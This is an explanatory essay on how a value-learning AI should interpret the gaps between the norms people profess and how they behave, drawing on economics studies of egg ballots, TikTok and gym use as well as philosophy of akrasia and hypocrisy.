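# When people's behaviour contradicts the norms they profess: which evidence a value learner should trust

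## What a value learner sees, and when words and deeds really conflict

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from what they do, say and ask for, and acts on the result. Designers turned to the idea because nobody knows how to write down in advance everything a machine should care about on people's behalf. These sources of evidence mostly agree. But many people believe that everyone should keep to the speed limit or eat less meat, and still do otherwise for years. This report calls a lasting difference between what a person professes and what they do "the gap". A value learner that finds such a gap has to decide how much weight to give the person's words and conduct, and its next action may depend on that decision.

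A value learner usually tries to infer a reward function, a numerical description of how much a person values each outcome or act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. The search requires an assumption about the planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. A common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the reward of that option and a larger value of the parameter β means fewer mistakes.

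Economists have argued over the same evidence for much longer. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or conversation. A revealed preference is inferred from a person's choices, on the assumption that they choose what they prefer. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Stafford imagines someone who holds forth about classical composers but whose top artist on Spotify is Taylor Swift, with 847 hours in the past year. A professed norm is a standard that a person or group says people ought to meet. It is broader than a stated preference because it covers other people as well as the speaker.

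### Maya's phone

Suppose a woman named Maya says that family dinners should be free of phones, but she has picked hers up at eighteen of the last twenty. Tonight, her AI assistant must either hold her notifications during dinner or let them through.

Maya picks up the phone nine times for every time she leaves it. On the Boltzmann assumption, a learner that trusts conduct infers that β times the reward for picking it up minus the reward for leaving it is the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. It therefore lets the notifications through, while a learner that trusts the norm holds them.

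Several well-known explanations could fit a person like Maya. One is akrasia, in which she judges that she ought to leave the phone alone but freely and knowingly picks it up anyway, perhaps because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Another is signalling, in which she praises phone-free dinners because it makes others think she is an attentive parent. A third is aspiration, in which she sincerely holds the norm as a goal for the family but does not expect to meet it yet.

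These stories call for different behaviour from the assistant, but all rest on the premise that Maya's words and conduct really conflict. A surprising number of gaps between what people say and what they do are not real conflicts.

### Gaps that close on a second look

In the simplest case, the person could not comply, or could do so only by making a sacrifice the norm was never meant to require. Stafford retells an economists' joke in which a man passing a showroom says he would like a sports car, and his economist friend replies that he wouldn't, since otherwise he would have bought one. Everybody understands the man to mean that he would like the car if he had the money, so his failure to buy it is evidence about what he can afford. If Maya is a doctor on call, or her father is in hospital, her eighteen pickups may likewise be evidence about her circumstances, and most people who want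 phones off the table would excuse her.

This excuse has limits. Nearly every norm takes some sacrifice to keep, and a person who drops one as soon as it becomes slightly inconvenient has shown how little they care about it. The excuse holds only if keeping the norm would take a greater sacrifice than the person understands it to require. Going an hour without football scores is surely within what the norm requires, but missing a call from the hospital is not.

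Ignorance can also produce a gap between words and deeds. Maya may not know that she has lapsed eighteen times; perhaps she remembers three or four lapses and would be appalled at the rest. A shopper who wants hens out of cages may believe that the eggs she buys are already cage-free. In these cases the conduct does not express a preference against the norm, because the person did not know she was acting against it. Telling her is the obvious remedy, and it also tests whether ignorance was the cause, since if the gap remains once she knows, it had some other cause.

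A third kind of false conflict comes from comparing the answer to a general question with a specific act. The classic case is *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), by the sociologist Richard LaPiere. He travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple when anti-Chinese prejudice was open and common, and hotels and restaurants served them almost without exception. When he later wrote to ask the same establishments whether they would accept Chinese guests, the great majority of those that answered said no. But the letter asked about a whole category of people, while the clerk at the desk faced two particular, courteous travellers accompanied by a white American. The person who answered the letter may also not have been the clerk. The study therefore does not prove that attitudes fail to predict behaviour, though readers have often taken it that way.

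The compatibility principle, which the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein developed in the 1970s, holds that an attitude predicts a behaviour well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. A person's view of "the environment" is a poor guide to whether she will take Thursday's bottles to the recycling point, and it would be much better to ask her about Thursday's bottles. Maya's norm concerns family dinners, so if eleven of the twenty recorded dinners were toast eaten alone at the counter, her assistant has compared the norm with meals it doesn't cover.

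This mistake is easy to make even in careful work. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested language models rather than people, asking each model for a general principle and then giving it specific choices. One general prompt asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. A later scenario had a car that could save five pedestrians only by striking two others. A model that answers yes to the first and chooses not to swerve in the second has not contradicted itself, because the first question was about one death, not two. Yet the method counts this kind of switch as a deviation between stated and revealed preference. Some of the other deviations they measured look more troubling. Still, a learner that scores people in the same way will mistake many consistent people for hypocrites.

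There is also hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to promise more in a survey than they deliver when the choice is real. People who say they would pay an extra dollar for eggs from better-treated hens don't have to pay it. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report a comparison by Lai and Yue of premiums estimated from experiments with premiums estimated from supermarket sales. The two estimates agreed for organic eggs, but the supermarket estimate was significantly lower for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs. Some of that difference may come from social desirability, the wish to give the answer that looks good, and some may come from people being poor at imagining what they would do in the shop. Either way, the survey answer was a bad measurement of what the person would do, and a learner should correct the measurement before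 drawing conclusions about the person's character.

### Voting for a rule and not following it alone

When a norm works only if many people follow it, a person's words and deeds can seem to conflict without really conflicting. Even if she knows all the facts, answers sincerely, and would find the rule only a modest burden, she isn't contradicting herself if she supports it but doesn't follow it when few others do.

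Eggs are the standard example. In 2008, about 63 percent of California's voters backed a ban on small cages for laying hens, while by Lusk's account 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. It reappeared in 2018 with Proposition 12, which required cage-free housing for all hens whose eggs are sold in the state. Woolley (2026) reports in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, a Berkeley dissertation, that the measure passed with 63 percent of the vote when about 70 percent of eggs sold came from caged hens and cage-free eggs were sold on the same shelves for roughly a dollar more per dozen. Vukina and colleagues put the cage-free share at only 14 percent. Even on Woolley's figures, at least a third of voters supported banning the kind of eggs they bought, assuming that voters shop like everyone else.

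That "if" needs checking, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by having the same people both buy and vote. Participants first used real money to choose among a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie, and chose again if the ban passed. In the control condition, about 80 percent of those who had picked the cheaper cookie voted to ban it.

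Ignorance explained some of the gap between votes and purchases. But Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that even when the experimenters made clear which cookie used which eggs, support for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. So these people mostly weren't confused about what they were buying.

Vukina and colleagues offer a simple model of how the two choices can fit together. Suppose a shopper dislikes caged eggs by λ dollars for every dozen sold in her area, whoever buys them. Cage-free eggs cost *p*₂ and conventional eggs *p*₁. When she shops, her choice removes one dozen caged eggs from the total, so she pays the premium only if λ is larger than *p*₂ − *p*₁. When she votes, she is choosing whether to remove her own dozen and also those of the *N*₁ other people who buy caged eggs. She therefore supports a ban whenever λ is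 larger than

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *N*₁).

Suppose cage-free eggs cost one dollar more per dozen and there are 99 other buyers. A shopper will choose cage-free eggs on her own only if sparing hens the cage is worth more than a dollar per dozen to her. She will vote to ban caged eggs if it is worth more than a cent per dozen, because the ban costs her the same dollar but changes all 100 buyers' eggs. Anyone whose value lies between a cent and a dollar will buy caged eggs and vote to ban them, acting on the same values both times.

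Woolley estimates the size of the difference in money. Supermarket scanner data gave a median willingness to pay of 11 cents a dozen for the cage-free label, against an average markup of $1.06. Woolley then estimated how much the ban would cost a buyer of conventional eggs in each of 19,061 voting precincts, and compared that cost with support for the ban. The raw comparison showed no relationship. But when Woolley isolated the price differences that came from supermarket chains' stocking decisions, and so had little to do with local taste, support fell as the cost rose. On these estimates, the median voter valued Proposition 12 at about $20 a year, including about $17 for the collective improvement that no shopper could buy alone.

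The $17 is a residual, though, so it includes the effect of anything the analyst left out. Because one voter among millions almost never decides a referendum, voting yes costs almost nothing. Some people may do it for the pleasure of having voted kindly, which economists call expressive voting. If so, part of the $17 reflects that pleasure, and a learner would be wrong to treat that part as concern for hens.

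In the cookie experiment, participants voted in groups of roughly five or roughly fifty. If the gap came from expressive voting, it should have been wider in the large groups, where a single vote matters less. The public-good reasoning in the model above also implies a wider gap in the large groups, because a ban there affects more eggs. Lusk reports that the gap was wider in the small groups, the opposite of what both explanations imply.

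This weakens the collective explanation, but less than it may seem to. In the model, the gap grows in proportion to *N*₁/(1 + *N*₁). That fraction is 0.75 with three caged-egg buyers in a group of five and 0.97 with thirty in a group of fifty, so most of the effect is present at five people and the further rise would be easy to miss. The model still doesn't explain a fall in the gap. Paul and colleagues found little evidence for either explanation. The remaining possibility, as Lusk describes it, is that people have more public-minded preferences when voting than when shopping. If so, the conflict is real after all and needs a theory.

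It also matters how common the pattern is. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical causes they could support by donating, by backing government action, or both. Most chose some of each, and close to 20 percent would vote for a law without giving anything themselves. The egg studies show that a consistent person could vote one way and shop the other, but not that most people who do so are consistent.

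### What students would pay to leave TikTok

Better evidence comes from an experiment that had the same people value both choices in money. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The main TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram sample had 235 users.

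Each student chose between keeping the account and giving it up for a sum of money, which rose or fell with each answer until the student's price was narrowed to a $20 range. A computer would later draw an offer, and only students whose price was below it could be invited to accept. They would be paid the offer, not the price they had named, so they had nothing to gain by naming a false one. The researchers told all the students that they would check profiles and ask for screenshots of app usage.

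Each student answered this kind of question under three conditions. In the first, nobody else at the university would leave. In the second, all the other participating students had also been offered money to leave. In the third, the student decided whether all participating students, including themselves, would leave or things would stay as they were.

| What the student prices | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
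|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when others have the same kind of offer | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everybody leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The sign changes in the last row. About 92 percent of TikTok users wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but 60 percent would have paid to have everyone leave. Among Instagram users, 46 percent would have paid to have everyone leave that platform. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that these students value TikTok at about $55 a month. That is correct as the price of leaving on their own, but badly wrong as a measure of whether they are glad that TikTok exists.

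Bursztyn and colleagues show formally how a person can choose to use a product and still prefer that it didn't exist. In their model, *u*(1, *X*) is a person's utility from using the product when a fraction *X* of others use it, and *u*(0, *X*) is their utility from not using it. Utility in a world without the product, *u*(0, 0), is set to zero. For a free product, the value of using it given what others do is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and the value of having it exist is *u*(1, *X*). A person is in a trap when the first value is positive and the second is negative. That can happen only if *u*(0, *X*) is negative, meaning that going without the product while others use it is worse than living in a world without it. Most economic work on such products assumes that *u*(0, *X*) is zero, which rules out the trap.

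Fear of missing out is the most obvious explanation for that hurt. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, and 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave this fear as their main reason. Some named addiction, and a person can be both trapped and short of self-control. The harm also reached people who did not use TikTok, 83 percent of whom would have paid something for a campus without it.

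One reason for caution is that only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation at all, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Another is that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram participants gave it about a 45 percent chance. Students may therefore have answered carelessly, but those who thought it more likely to happen put an even more negative value on the platform, the opposite of what careless answers would produce. The researchers also asked the same questions about map apps, which hardly anybody uses for fear of being left out. The value of maps also dropped when the choice covered everyone, so some of the drop for TikTok may have nothing to do with missing out, but the value of maps stayed well above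 zero.

One further result doesn't fit the usual suspicion of surveys, because TikTok users' answers were more favourable to the product than their willingness to pay to remove it. Only 33 percent told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without TikTok, but 60 percent would have paid to remove it from campus for a month. The compatibility principle suggests one reason, since the survey question was about a world without TikTok and the payment was for a month without it at one's own university.

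Maya's dinners may have the same structure. She might value a dinner without phones at 0, one where everyone scrolls at −3, and one where everyone scrolls except her at −5. When the others have their phones out, she gains 2 by picking up hers, so she does. She would gain another 3 if everyone put their phones away. Inverse reinforcement learning on her twenty dinners can recover the 2, but if the others had their phones out every time, it cannot recover the 3, even with two hundred more dinners of the same kind. An assistant that lets her notifications through leaves her at −3. One that tries to honour her norm by keeping only Maya off her phone moves her to −5 if it succeeds, which she would consider worse than doing nothing.

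### Does this gap need explaining?

Before a value learner attributes the apparent conflict to akrasia, signalling or aspiration, it should consider five questions about the case. It can answer most of them with a little more evidence about Maya.

1. Do the words and the record concern the same thing? Count only the dinners that Maya would call family dinners.
2. Did she know? Show her the figure of eighteen and see whether the next twenty look different.
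3. Could she have complied at a cost that her norm expects people to bear? Set aside the nights when she was on call.
4. Would she say the same if her answer took effect? Ask whether to hold the notifications tonight, which is harder to answer idly than a question about how families ought to live.
5. Would she comply if the others did? Compare the two dinners when she left the phone alone with the rest, and see who else had one out.

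If the answer to the last question is probably yes, the assistant can offer to hold the whole family's notifications from seven to eight, provided the family agrees. If Maya accepts and leaves her phone alone, her norm and her conduct never conflicted. But if she accepts and still gets up at ten past seven to fetch her phone from the drawer, when there are no phones on the table, there is a gap between her norm and her conduct to explain.

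## Akrasia: failing to do what one judges best

Suppose that at ten past seven Maya is walking to the drawer and thinking clearly that she ought to leave the phone in it. If she takes it out anyway, and nobody is forcing her, that is a clear case of akrasia.

The usual definition comes from a 1970 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains it, a person is akratic when she acts intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Because of the last condition, a diner who orders chocolate mousse while admitting that dry cereal is healthier need not be akratic, since she may well think the mousse is better overall. Maya isn't akratic either if at breakfast she disapproved of phones but by dinner has decided that one look is fine, because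 she has changed her mind.

### Davidson's puzzle

Plato's Socrates denied that anyone acts this way, and in 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued for a similar view. On his account, sincerely accepting that one ought to do something includes accepting a command to oneself to do it, and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if they can. So someone who seems akratic either couldn't help it or didn't really mean "ought", and perhaps meant only that other people would say she ought to. If Hare is right, a value learner can infer people's judgements directly from their free choices. The economist Bryan Caplan also denies that akrasia exists.

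Davidson was certain that it does exist, but he saw why people doubt it. Three claims all look true and seem unable to be true together:

1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, she will do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If a person judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

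If Maya judges that leaving the phone would be better, the second claim implies that she wants to leave it more than she wants to take it. The first claim then implies that she leaves it, but she takes it.

Davidson's proposed solution was to distinguish two judgements. A detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, Maya can think that all her reasons taken together favour leaving the phone without concluding outright that leaving it is better. Only the outright conclusion brings a stronger desire to leave the phone, and the akratic person never reaches that conclusion. Her judgements are consistent, but she is irrational because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on all the available reasons.

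Most philosophers since then have thought this leaves out the hard case. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to stop and that he isn't stupid enough to think otherwise, but that he is still drinking. He seems to have reached the outright conclusion that stopping is best and ignored it.

It seems more natural to give up the second claim. Alfred Mele argued that the strength of a want can be out of line with how highly the person rates its object, especially when the reward is close. Critics reply that if the want is strong and alien enough, the person starts to look compelled rather than free. That is surely true in some cases, but J. L. Austin's example of a diner who calmly helps himself to two portions of ice cream is a good counterexample to the idea that it is true in all of them. A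 value learner can therefore adopt, as a working assumption, Mele's modest point that what a person thinks best and what moves her can differ without her losing control.

A value learner also has to be careful about what "best" means. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter asked people to imagine that they had agreed to help an acquaintance or colleague move furniture, and that friends then invited them to the lake. Of those who said they would keep their word, about 31 percent had rated the day at the lake as more valuable, all things considered. They literally fit Davidson's definition, but nobody would call them weak-willed. The choices were hypothetical, and some people may have been rating enjoyment rather than overall value, although the result held up in a second study that told participants to weigh everything. A learner that relied only on these ratings would still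 have helped these people break their promises.

### Breaking a resolution

In 1999 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that weakness of will, as ordinary people understand it, is giving up a resolution too easily, not akrasia. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention someone forms to hold out against an inclination she expects to feel later. Suppose she resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday. Skipping the run because she has broken her leg shows no weakness, but skipping it because she feels lazy does, since the resolution was meant to overcome that laziness.

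A person can be akratic without being weak-willed in Holton's sense, or weak-willed without being akratic. If Maya never made a resolution about her phone but thinks she shouldn't be holding it while she does, she is akratic. If she resolved on Sunday to keep the phone away and by Tuesday has persuaded herself that a quick look does no harm, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic, because she now approves of what she is doing. Holton later softened his claim about ordinary usage. He and May ran experiments and concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the everyday notion is a loose cluster without a single definition.

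The distinction still matters for an assistant that asks Maya what she wants at ten past seven. If she is akratic, she will say the phone should be in the drawer. If she has rationalised, she will say the phone is fine, and her words will match her conduct. In that case her Sunday resolution is better evidence, because she made it knowing that this mood would come. But resolutions can be silly. Holton's example is resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and keeping that resolution at all costs would make things worse.

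### Two addicts who behave alike

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts with the same overpowering craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving. He also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to determine what he does. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Both take the drug, so logs of their conduct might be identical. But the unwilling addict would be grateful if an assistant deleted the dealer's number, while the willing addict would be furious.

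Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which of one's desires should win. Gary Watson objected that this is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the craving. That is a good objection to Frankfurt's theory of what makes a will free, but it weakens the example less, which shows that people who act identically can differ in what they endorse.

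The unwilling addict may not be akratic, since akrasia requires freedom and he can't resist. Philosophers disagree about whether real addiction counts. Nick Heather classes it as a special kind of akrasia, while Edmund Henden replies that many addicts put in as much effort as people normally need to succeed at something. The person's values may be the same on either view, but the help a learner could usefully give is different. A reminder might be enough for Maya but useless to someone acting under a compulsion.

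### Present bias

Economists usually study lapses without mentioning judgement. Their standard model is a formula for how a person with present bias chooses. If *u*ₜ is her utility in period *t*, she chooses at time *t* so as to maximise

*u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + δ³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …).

The parameter δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in the earlier Boltzmann formula, reduces the weight of the whole future relative to the present. When β is 1, there is no present bias.

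Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, gives the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $105 in 31 days. If β is 0.9, discounting by δ is negligible over so short a time, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility on the day it arrives, then today the two sums are worth 90 and 94.5, because both are in the future. The person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 30 the $100 is available immediately and counts in full, while the $105 is still worth 94.5, so she takes the $100. Any β below about 0.95 gives the same reversal. Without β she can't reverse her choice, because she compares 100 with 105δ on both dates.

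This model describes changing preferences, but akrasia is narrower. In the formula, she chooses on day 30 what she then prefers, but no term represents what she then judges best. She may be akratic, may have rationalised her choice, or may no longer see any reason to wait.

The model also doesn't settle which of her preferences should count. Ostapiuk sides with the long-term intention, arguing that following it supports a person's autonomy. The economist Thomas Schelling was less sure. He considered Captain Ahab, whose crew hold him down and burn the stump of his leg to save his life while he begs them to stop. Ahab is glad afterwards, but Schelling pointed out that by then he feels no pain, so his gratitude can't show that the pain was worth it. A spoiled dinner is a much easier case, but the same caution applies to treating later gratitude as decisive.

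### Gym members and phone users

In the best-known field study, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent of the monthly members would have been better off paying by the visit. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but the actual figure was 4.17. Members who quit cancelled an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit.

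A learner told to trust behaviour gets conflicting evidence, because signing a gym contract and staying at home are both behaviour. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn that an analyst who saw only the contracts would conclude that monthly members go at least twice a week.

The study is weaker evidence of akrasia than its fame suggests. Its authors favour overconfidence as the explanation, but members could be overconfident about their future self-control or about their future efficiency, meaning how easily a visit will fit into the day. A member whose meetings keep overrunning may judge every evening that going straight home is best, in which case she made a bad forecast but did not act against her own judgement. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings, though not the inflated predictions.

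In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied the conflict more directly. They installed an app that recorded screen time on the phones of about 2,000 American adults. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit once they had reached it, so they had to decide on their limits in advance. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Use of six tempting apps, which included Instagram, YouTube and web browsers, fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks.

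The main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of those apps. To calculate this, the researchers needed a second treatment, which paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. In the model, using the apps today therefore makes using them tomorrow more attractive, and permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day.

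The 22-minute figure deserves more trust than the 48-minute one because it was measured, while the latter depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. The participants had also volunteered through social media advertisements early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideals. The model leaves out the influence of other people's use, which mattered so much in the TikTok experiment. Even if the 31 percent estimate is right, more than two thirds of the use would remain, so an assistant that treated all of Maya's scrolling as a lapse would probably be wrong about most of it.

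### Does wanting a commitment device prove akrasia?

Those self-imposed limits suggest akrasia but may not prove it. A commitment device is anything that restricts or penalises a person's own future choices, and someone who always expected to act on her best judgement would seem to have no use for one.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this reading on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so choosing it looks like an attempt to commit oneself to going, and 49 percent chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64 percent chose the conditional offer, and when it was 16, 32 percent did.

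The researchers also offered members $80 on the condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted these contracts. Some people may exercise too much, but they shouldn't be the same people who need a push to exercise more. Yet Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. They ruled out that members had simply confused the two kinds of contract. Their main explanation is that people value unfamiliar offers with considerable random error, so some accept contracts they have no real use for.

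Other results support the same conclusion. Taking a contract was unrelated to separate measures of self-control problems. When the researchers told members about their past attendance and warned them that people at this gym overestimate their visits, demand fell for the contracts to go more often. This makes sense because a member who recognises her weakness can also see that she will probably miss the target and lose the money. Those who took the contracts exercised more, but the researchers estimate that the contracts left them $8 to $19 worse off on average, depending on the target.

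Carrera and colleagues still found evidence of self-control problems among the members, using another measure. A member who expects to go eight times should value a small rise in a per-visit reward at eight times that rise. If she will pay more, the extra is what she would pay for the added incentive to go. On average, members valued an additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00.

The researchers estimated from these answers and actual attendance that members had an average β of 0.55 but behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. They put the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66. Ignoring δ, a member with those averages wants, in advance, to go whenever the effort will cost her less than $9.66. She expects to go if it costs less than about $8.10, but on the day she goes only if it costs less than 0.55 × $9.66, or about $5.30. If the effort costs $7, she wants and expects to go,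 but stays at home. If it costs $9, she still wants in advance to go, but correctly expects not to. A learner should therefore distinguish "I'll go tomorrow" from "I want to go tomorrow", because the first is a forecast, and people can be wrong about it without being wrong about what they want.

Allcott and colleagues argue that the criticism applies less to their study. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Use of the limits also correlated strongly with other measures of self-control problems, unlike use of the gym contracts. This defence is reasonable. Accepting an odd offer once is poor evidence of akrasia, but keeping a limit for months when one could drop it is much better evidence, particularly if the person says she wants to cut down.

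### What an akratic lapse tells a learner

If Maya is akratic, her norm is the better guide to her values, and her lapses are evidence about temptation. The simple Boltzmann learner can't represent this, because its model of choice rules out picking the worse of two options most of the time.

Present bias could also explain Maya's behaviour. Suppose looking at her phone gives her 4 units of pleasure now and 6 units of regret later, and she multiplies anything in the future by β = 0.5. At the table, the look is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so she takes it. At breakfast, when both the pleasure and the regret are in the future, it is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she wants the phone away. The same values produce both choices. Some algorithms try to infer such biases from data, and some user models divide a person into two systems, but the learner has to account for the bias in some form.

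Maya's lapses are still worth recording because they might show that she gives in when her phone is within reach or the conversation slows, but rarely when the phone is charging upstairs. Knowing this, an assistant could offer at breakfast to hold her notifications from seven to eight, and let her cancel the arrangement the next morning.

Her answer to that offer also tests the diagnosis. If she regularly chooses at breakfast to let the notifications through, the nearness of the phone doesn't explain why she breaks her norm, and present bias is the wrong explanation. If she changes her mind only on evenings when her sister has texted about a sick child, she is responding to something she learned after breakfast, which isn't a sign of weakness. If she were asked whether she would like the urge to disappear and, like Frankfurt's willing addict, wanted to keep it, that would also count against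 akrasia.

The case is harder when the akratic person's judgement is mistaken. Nomy Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, although she is restless and sad and her talents lie elsewhere. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her own judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still faulty, since she ignored her own conclusion. They may be right, but an assistant that kept her enrolled would serve her badly. Lasting relief after a lapse, where one would expect regret, is a reason to doubt the person's judgement as well as her conduct.

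If Maya praises phone-free dinners only when her mother-in-law is at the table, and turns down every offer of help in private, she probably isn't akratic. Hare's suspicion would then be right about her, and by "ought" she would mean what other people think she should do.

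## Hypocrisy and signalling: professing a norm for its social reward

Maya has a reason to praise phone-free dinners whether or not she cares about them, because doing so earns her mother-in-law's approval. People call it hypocrisy when someone professes a norm she doesn't live by and gains moral credit she hasn't earned. A value learner needs finer distinctions, because the wish for credit can make people's words differ from their conduct in several ways.

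The simplest case is lying. Maya knows she sees nothing wrong with phones at dinner but says otherwise because of who is listening, so her words are not evidence of her own view.

Maya might instead be deceiving herself. On Mele's account, roughly, people deceive themselves when a wish biases how they treat the evidence and leaves them with a false belief that the evidence counts against. Maya may treat every lapse as an exception and so sincerely believe that she keeps her phone away at dinner. Showing her the figure of eighteen would correct her if she were honestly mistaken, but a self-deceived person would explain it away.

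Words and conduct can also conflict without any deceit. Maya might say that phones don't belong at the table and cheerfully admit that hers is usually there. Neither an akratic person nor someone who has never thought of applying her rule to herself need be deceiving anyone.

Finally, she may be signalling without knowing it. Signalling is speech or action that serves to make others believe something about oneself, whether or not one intends it. Perhaps Maya's friends nodded whenever she complained about phones, and she gradually complained more. She could hold the norm sincerely and know exactly how often she breaks it, yet not realise that she keeps talking about it because her friends approve.

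### Is hypocrisy more than lying or weakness?

The philosopher Bartel, in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019), argues that every case of hypocrisy is one of two familiar faults. A deceptive hypocrite lies about how she is disposed to act and doesn't value what she praises. An akratic hypocrite values what she praises but fails to live up to it, like a gambler who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong, campaigns against it and still places the occasional bet. Bartel thinks that calling someone a hypocrite adds nothing once we have said which of these faults she has.

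Behaviour does not always expose insincerity. In one of Bartel's examples, a person in a wealthy town declares a duty to give money to every homeless person they meet. They would refuse if asked, but nobody ever asks. Their record contains no conflict with their words, so a learner that only checks for such conflicts will classify the declaration as sincere.

Rossi, in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, defends a single account of hypocrisy. A hypocrite's words, acts or attitudes are inconsistent with each other and express values she holds or pretends to hold. The inconsistency must also reflect badly on her in one of four ways. She may be pretending to be better than she is for some advantage, falsely presenting herself as exemplary, complacent about her own conduct, or unfairly partial to herself or people she favours.

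The biblical King David is a good test of the two accounts. He slept with another man's wife and had the man killed. When the prophet Nathan told him a story about a rich man who slaughtered a poor man's only lamb, David was furious, and Nathan replied that David was that man. On one of Rossi's readings, David had been too complacent to judge his own conduct at all, and hadn't deceived anyone, even himself.

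Bartel could still call David akratic, because Bartel applies the term to anyone who sincerely believes something and sometimes acts inconsistently with it. But Davidson's definition requires a judgement that David never made. The difference matters in practice because David needed someone to point out that his rule applied to him, not help with resisting temptation.

Nathan's method might work on Maya too. Her assistant could ask what she thinks of a parent who picks up a phone at eighteen dinners out of twenty, then tell her that she is the parent. If she disapproves before she knows, that is some evidence that she holds the norm, though weaker evidence if she is trying to impress the assistant.

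Rossi's account describes what people object to in hypocrisy better than Bartel's does, but a learner shouldn't use it to measure sincerity. Rossi imagines two preachers who commit an act they have condemned. The first confesses and resigns. The second feels guilty each time but never tries to change, and fumes at others for the same weakness. Only the second is a hypocrite, but both sincerely think the act is wrong.

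Conversely, a person can profess values he despises without having a bad character. Philosophers discuss a Jew living under Nazi occupation who praises the Nazis in public to avoid suspicion. Eva Kittay considers him a blameless hypocrite, while Rossi doubts that he is a hypocrite. On either view, his praise is not evidence of what he values.

### What ordinary people call hypocritical

People use the word "hypocritical" more broadly than most philosophers' definitions allow. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, gave short stories to 959 psychology students at an American university and asked whether the person in each story was hypocritical. Some stories differed only in how candid the person was. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

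| Story | Admits it | Doesn't mention it | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent forbids the drink and drugs he used at 17 | 57 | 54 | 69 |
| Woman condemns premarital sex but has had it | 73 | 94 | 96 |
| Man says people should eat only healthy food but eats fast food | 46 | 84 | 97 |
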